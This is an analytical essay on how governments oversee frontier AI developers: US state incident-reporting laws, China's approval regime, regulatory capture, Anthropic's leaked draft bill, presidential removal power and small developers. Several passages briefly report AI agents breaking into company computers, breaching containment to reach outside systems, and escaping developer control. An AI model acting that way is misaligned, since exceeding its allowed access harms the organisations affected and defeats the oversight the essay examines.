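California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and most others within 15 days. The state attorney general can sue companies that break the law. Developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally, so California officials have a right to some information that federal officials don't.

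The law might not have covered most of the summer's breaches. It generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and an agent can break into a company's computers without injuring anyone.

New York's RAISE Act will require similar safety frameworks from 1 January 2027, along with incident reports within 72 hours. It creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and lets the attorney general seek up to $3 million for repeated violations. In Illinois, SB 315 will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Another California measure, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

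The states have lawyers for this work, but none appears to have a group of model evaluators like UK AISI's. States rely on developers and auditors to be truthful, and can sue if they discover a lie. Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that generally only Congress can override these laws.

### China

China has required checks before release for longer than any of these governments. Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, has required companies to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment before the public can use it. A company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and works reliably.

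Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a national standards committee, works out the details. A standard from April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk and sets numerical pass marks for a model's answers. The committee's guidance on AI emergencies classifies incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and sets out how companies should prepare for each stage. This guidance and the broader AI Safety Governance Framework are not binding, but a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to take the committee's advice seriously.

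Companies take part through a state-backed group, the AI Industry Alliance. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. Five more joined when the promises were updated in July 2025 to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that could stop a model's development or release.

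China has the three things American reformers want to bring together: a regulator that can refuse approval, a technical committee and an organised industry. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. A model could pass every test of its political content and still help someone make a biological weapon. The stricter red lines come from the voluntary framework, and the public can't easily check whether companies respect them.

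The World Internet Conference, a Chinese institution, found a similar gap in its study of 24 countries. Most had done fairly well at setting up institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying that companies comply. Chinese companies and researchers contributed heavily, and the Conference says the study is not a ranking of governments. Still, the pattern fits the EU AI Office better than UK AISI.

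### The five tasks

In the table below, a task is done if a government's arrangements cover every leading developer in its market, deal with catastrophic risks and don't depend on the developers' consent. A task is partly done if the arrangements meet only some of these conditions.

| Task | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing tests and thresholds | Partly: secret standards for hacking only | Partly: UK AISI designs tests but can't set thresholds | Partly: the Code sets a method, and companies set thresholds | Partly: detailed standards, mostly for content |
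| Checking models before release | Partly: voluntary | Partly: voluntary | Partly: developers must assess models, but the Office need not test each one | Partly: compulsory, mostly for content |
| Sharing news of incidents and threats | Partly: state duties and voluntary federal guidance | Partly: UK AISI passes on what it finds | Partly: a duty to tell officials, not rivals | Partly: a duty to report, with less attention to catastrophes |
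| Delaying together | Not done | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Penalising rule-breakers | Partly: modest state fines | Not done | Partly: large fines available, none announced | Partly: the CAC can keep a service off the market |

Some of these marks are borderline. The European Union nearly completes the reporting task because it requires every developer with a high-risk model on its market to report serious incidents. But a report helps other developers only if officials warn them, and the Office has no public record of doing so quickly.

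Even a government with full powers would face a scientific problem in testing AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely an agent behaves, even when it only books a flight. Evaluators used to check whether the agent had made the right booking. But an agent can make the right booking and still make a serious mistake along the way, so evaluators now need to examine every step.

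The United States delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same summer, but through separate talks about each model rather than a joint delay. The European Commission could restrict several models under the same law, but it would have to make a case against each one, and their developers could continue operating in other markets.

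## Industry capture and political control

Supporters of a regulator expect companies to bend an industry body to their own interests, and supporters of self-regulation expect politicians to do the same to a regulator. To prove that either has happened, a critic has to show that someone had a way to influence the overseer, used it, and changed a decision by doing so. Much of the evidence about AI shows that someone tried to influence a decision, but less of it shows that they succeeded.

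### How companies capture a regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to serve the firms it oversees. It seldom involves bribery, because companies have many lawful ways to influence regulators.

Lobbying is the most visible form of industry influence. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $260,000 on it in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to about $3 million over the same period. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, though on all issues, not only AI. Companies also spend money on elections. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterms and then took back $25 million, according to a journalist quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Voters then elected a Congress that seems more supportive of regulation than the last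 one, which is presumably not the result Meta wanted.

Officials may also go easy on a company that might later hire them. A CAISI scientist could earn several times as much at a developer, so the temptation is strong. Research on other agencies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later employed them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. Testing a model seems closer to examining a patent, since the official makes a technical judgment that few outsiders can check.

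A regulator that depends on companies for information may come to see the problem as they do. A Los Angeles Times columnist worries that CAISI could become the industry's "cat's paw", because nearly every AI company belongs to an AI standards consortium run by CAISI's parent body, NIST. Membership alone is weak evidence of capture, since any standards group needs the companies' engineers. CAISI's reliance on voluntary access is more worrying, because it gives the agency an incentive not to antagonize the companies.

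Large companies can gain from strict rules if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Suppose compliance costs every firm $10 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. Something like this happened when the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites quickly cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15%, and that the vendor market became about 17% more concentrated.

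An industry can also lobby for the regulator it prefers. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency tycoon, urged Congress to give oversight of digital assets to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The columnist thinks he chose it because it was underfunded and overworked, while the SEC was well funded and sceptical of cryptocurrency. He sees a parallel with OpenAI, which wants CAISI to be the main AI regulator. But OpenAI also wants CAISI built up, so the parallel holds only if Congress gives CAISI the role without the extra funding.

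In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, for example through funding, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned influence through the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies. The experts worried mostly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

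The study records what 17 informed people believed, so it can't show how often any method changed a decision. It also predates most of the laws and bills now in dispute. But it suggests that a ban on officials taking industry jobs would leave the most common routes of influence open. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding more of the field from sources other than the companies.

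### Anthropic's draft bill

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft federal bill on AI safety, which Politico published on 16 October. Three parts of the draft dismayed many of the company's usual allies.

1. Developers would pay the outside evaluators who check them. The payment couldn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence.
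2. The bill would override state laws on disclosing frontier risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of California's SB 53. It would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
3. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. The expected damage would have to exceed $1 billion, or the dead and badly hurt would have to number more than 50. The cause would also have to be a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

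Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to take this prediction seriously.

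Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin complained that the bill did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. That complaint is slightly unfair, because the department would already have had to prove a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. His objection about the states is stronger, because the bill would take away powers that state courts have today.

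Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With the states excluded too, only Congress could tighten the rules. This may be the draft's worst fault, because models are changing much faster than Congress passes laws. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft also broke with Anthropic's position. In June the company had said that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic was proposing, and critics found the draft weaker.

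Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". He said the power to block was substantial enough to need protection against abuse, but the bar for using it could not be so high that nobody ever did. The casualty and damage thresholds came from California law, and he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic was still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", although its June framework had suggested assigning assessors at random.

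Cimino answered some of the criticism. Mowshowitz objected that a breach like the one at Hugging Face would not trigger anything under such high thresholds. That breach would not have justified blocking a model, but Cimino said developers would have to report any model that broke containment and reached outside systems. He also pointed out that a court could halt a model that a company used only internally.

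CNA reported that the draft barred every other federal agency from suspending a model, but Cimino said that it left export controls and other national security powers in place. This disagreement remains unresolved. If CNA was right, the draft would prevent the government from repeating what it did to Anthropic in June.

That history makes the company's motives hard to read. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Bullock noted that someone who took safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. Limits on the executive would protect Anthropic from a hostile president, but also from a regulator with good grounds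 to act against it.

The episode shows a fairly ordinary attempt to influence the law, but not capture, because Congress has not adopted the bill. Publication seems to have worked as a check. By 20 October, four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) was reporting in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would change the bill.

Anthropic is not known to have published a revised bill yet, but Amodei's proposal of 30 November is stricter. According to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, and states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. The authorities could also block the training or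 use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) still consider the proposal too weak.

### The president's power to dismiss

Americans have traditionally protected regulatory agencies from politics by making their leaders hard to fire. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC. The law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. He told the commissioners that their continued service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

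On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had acted lawfully. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had supported independent agencies for 90 years. The majority's reasoning was roughly this:

1. The Constitution lets the president remove subordinates who exercise executive power.
2. Making binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing on behalf of the United States are all uses of executive power.
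3. The FTC does all of these things.
4. So Congress cannot restrict the president's power to remove its commissioners.

An AI regulator with real authority would do at least one of these things, so Congress probably could not protect its head either. The Federal Reserve may be an exception because of its long tradition of independence, which a new AI agency would lack. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia University law professor quoted in ABA Journal, called the ruling "extraordinarily broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil service protections. Other precedents still protect many federal workers. If courts weakened those too, the staff who test models would have reason to fear reporting an unwelcome result.

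The ruling affects some proposals more than others. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both rely on the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could already dismiss. The ruling would do much more damage to a new commission like the one Senators Welch and Bennet want, because independence is one of the main reasons to create a commission. The dissent's list of affected agencies also includes the SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which back FINRA and the nuclear industry's institute.

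A reasonable argument for presidential control is that voters can hold a president responsible for a regulator that fails, and a president can dismiss an official who has grown too close to the industry. An independent commissioner captured by the companies could stay in office for years. But the same power lets a president dismiss an official for being strict with a company the president favours, or for treating a company the president dislikes fairly.

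Thomas argues that a self-regulatory organisation could recover some of the lost independence, because the president cannot remove the board of a private non-profit. He proposes that only the board can dismiss its members and that they serve staggered terms of more than four years, so that no president could replace them all in one term.

This protection is only partial. The president could still pressure the SRO by dismissing the head of its supervising agency. Thomas would require that agency to give reasons, take public comments and answer to the courts. The courts might also decide that the board is part of the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down extra job protection for members of the accounting industry's oversight board, whom the SEC appoints. Thomas suggests that Congress might name the first independent members of an AI board, or have a committee with political representatives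 choose them. Either method would make the board look more like a public body.

### Favouritism

Most of the evidence of government hostility towards a particular company concerns Anthropic. The administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, after a dispute over limits on the military use of its models, and the June order kept its most advanced models off the market for nearly three weeks. The timing is suspicious, but the order also followed a specific warning about the models' safeguards, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to delay a model soon afterwards. Without seeing the government's reasons, outsiders can't rule out either a grudge or a genuine concern.

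The best evidence of favour towards a company concerns Nvidia. Lau and colleagues report that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal with national security implications. They report that the board took him back 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it to do so. A president willing to intervene in that decision may also be willing to influence whom the company's regulator investigates.

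Export policy comes closer to regulation. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure, and a transfer to prosecutors can mean a case is getting more serious. In November the department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies, so Nvidia's influence evidently had limits.

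House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions, but they have not proved that this happened. The question matters for AI safety because several bills would make the commerce secretary the person who can stop a dangerous model.

The Nvidia case also shows that capture and political control can be the same thing. A company that wanted to capture an independent commission had to win over several members from both parties, whose terms outlasted a presidency. If one person can dismiss all the members, the company may need to persuade only that person.

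### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Effect on industry capture | Effect on political control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board majority | Reduces it, if members have no business with the companies | Reduces it, unless politicians choose the members |
| Fixed terms | May worsen it, because a captured member is hard to remove | Reduce it on a private board, but can no longer protect most agency heads |
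| Assigned evaluators | Reduces it, because developers can't pick a lenient one | May worsen it, if an official can steer the choice |
| Published reasons | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Court review | May worsen it, because rich companies can afford long cases | Reduces it |
| Whistleblower protection | Reduces it, if it covers company staff | Reduces it, if it covers officials too |

Whether a majority is independent depends on how one defines independence. An AI expert could pass FINRA's test, which concerns business relationships with member firms, and still own shares in Google or hope for a job at OpenAI. Thomas also wants independent members to have the industry's respect. This would help them persuade companies, but it is risky if it means choosing people who never upset those companies.

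Random assignment makes it harder for either side to choose the evaluator. It works only if someone keeps weak or partisan firms off the list of candidates, so it needs the licensing that Anthropic's draft left out. But if the president's appointees controlled the licences, they could remove an evaluator that had embarrassed a favoured company.

Court review protects a company from an arbitrary order, but its timing matters. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court before a model came off the market. Mowshowitz would let the government act first and the company quickly challenge the action. Workplace safety law, which Cimino mentioned as a comparison, offers something in between. A judge can order a stop to an imminent danger before hearing from the employer, but the order lasts at most five days. A similar rule for AI would limit the damage from both a dangerous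 model and a vindictive order.

Publishing the reasons for decisions and protecting whistleblowers can also reduce both dangers, and unlike an independent majority, these safeguards don't depend on who chooses the board. Officials could keep technical details secret and still publish which test a model failed and what its developer had to do next, so that competitors could see whether they were being treated the same. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI both support compulsory whistleblower protection across the industry. Neither safeguard can force an overseer to act, so they would have to supplement the others.

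### Smaller and open-model developers

Small developers could avoid most of the costs of regulation if the law exempted them. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would apply to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. A start-up that spent $900 million a year on AI research and had little revenue would be exempt, however dangerous its model was. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

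Thomas would instead include start-ups that build frontier models and let them vote on the SRO's rules. He thinks the cost of taking part would be trivial compared with the cost of computing power. That is probably true for a company training such a model, but one vote among a dozen would not protect it from rules that suited everyone else. A public regulator has no product to protect, and it could waive fees for small firms, as the FDA does for a small company's first drug application. But the head of a start-up is much less likely than Huang to reach the president by phone.

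Open-weight models are harder to fit into either system, because the developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In Thomas's plan, the businesses that deploy these models would have no seat in the SRO. The supervising agency could keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense. Businesses would also have to declare, under threat of penalty, that they had not altered a model in ways that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous. A hospital that retrained an open model on its own records might struggle to know whether it had done so.

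The companies' stated views reflect these worries. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Cohere has pushed back against the larger companies' calls for regulation in a blog post about who gets to define the rules. During the 2023 negotiations over the EU AI Act, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued for regulating products that use AI instead of the underlying models. More than 100 start-up founders opposed SB 1047 in a 2024 letter organised by the investment firm Y Combinator, partly because they feared that developers of open models would be held responsible for how other people used them.

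These companies have a commercial interest in light rules, while the largest developers have one in rules they can easily afford. But BetaKit reported that Cohere and Mistral had both signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" by November 2026, so they don't reject every shared commitment. Company size also doesn't reliably predict support for open models. Google joined a statement endorsing them in July, a month after proposing an industry-funded regulator, and Meta, another large company, opposes a national regulator altogether.

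A small developer below the threshold would probably notice little difference between a regulator and an industry body. One just above it would probably be safer with a regulator that had to publish its reasons than with an industry body in which its largest competitors voted. That could easily change if the regulator took its instructions from a president those competitors knew well.
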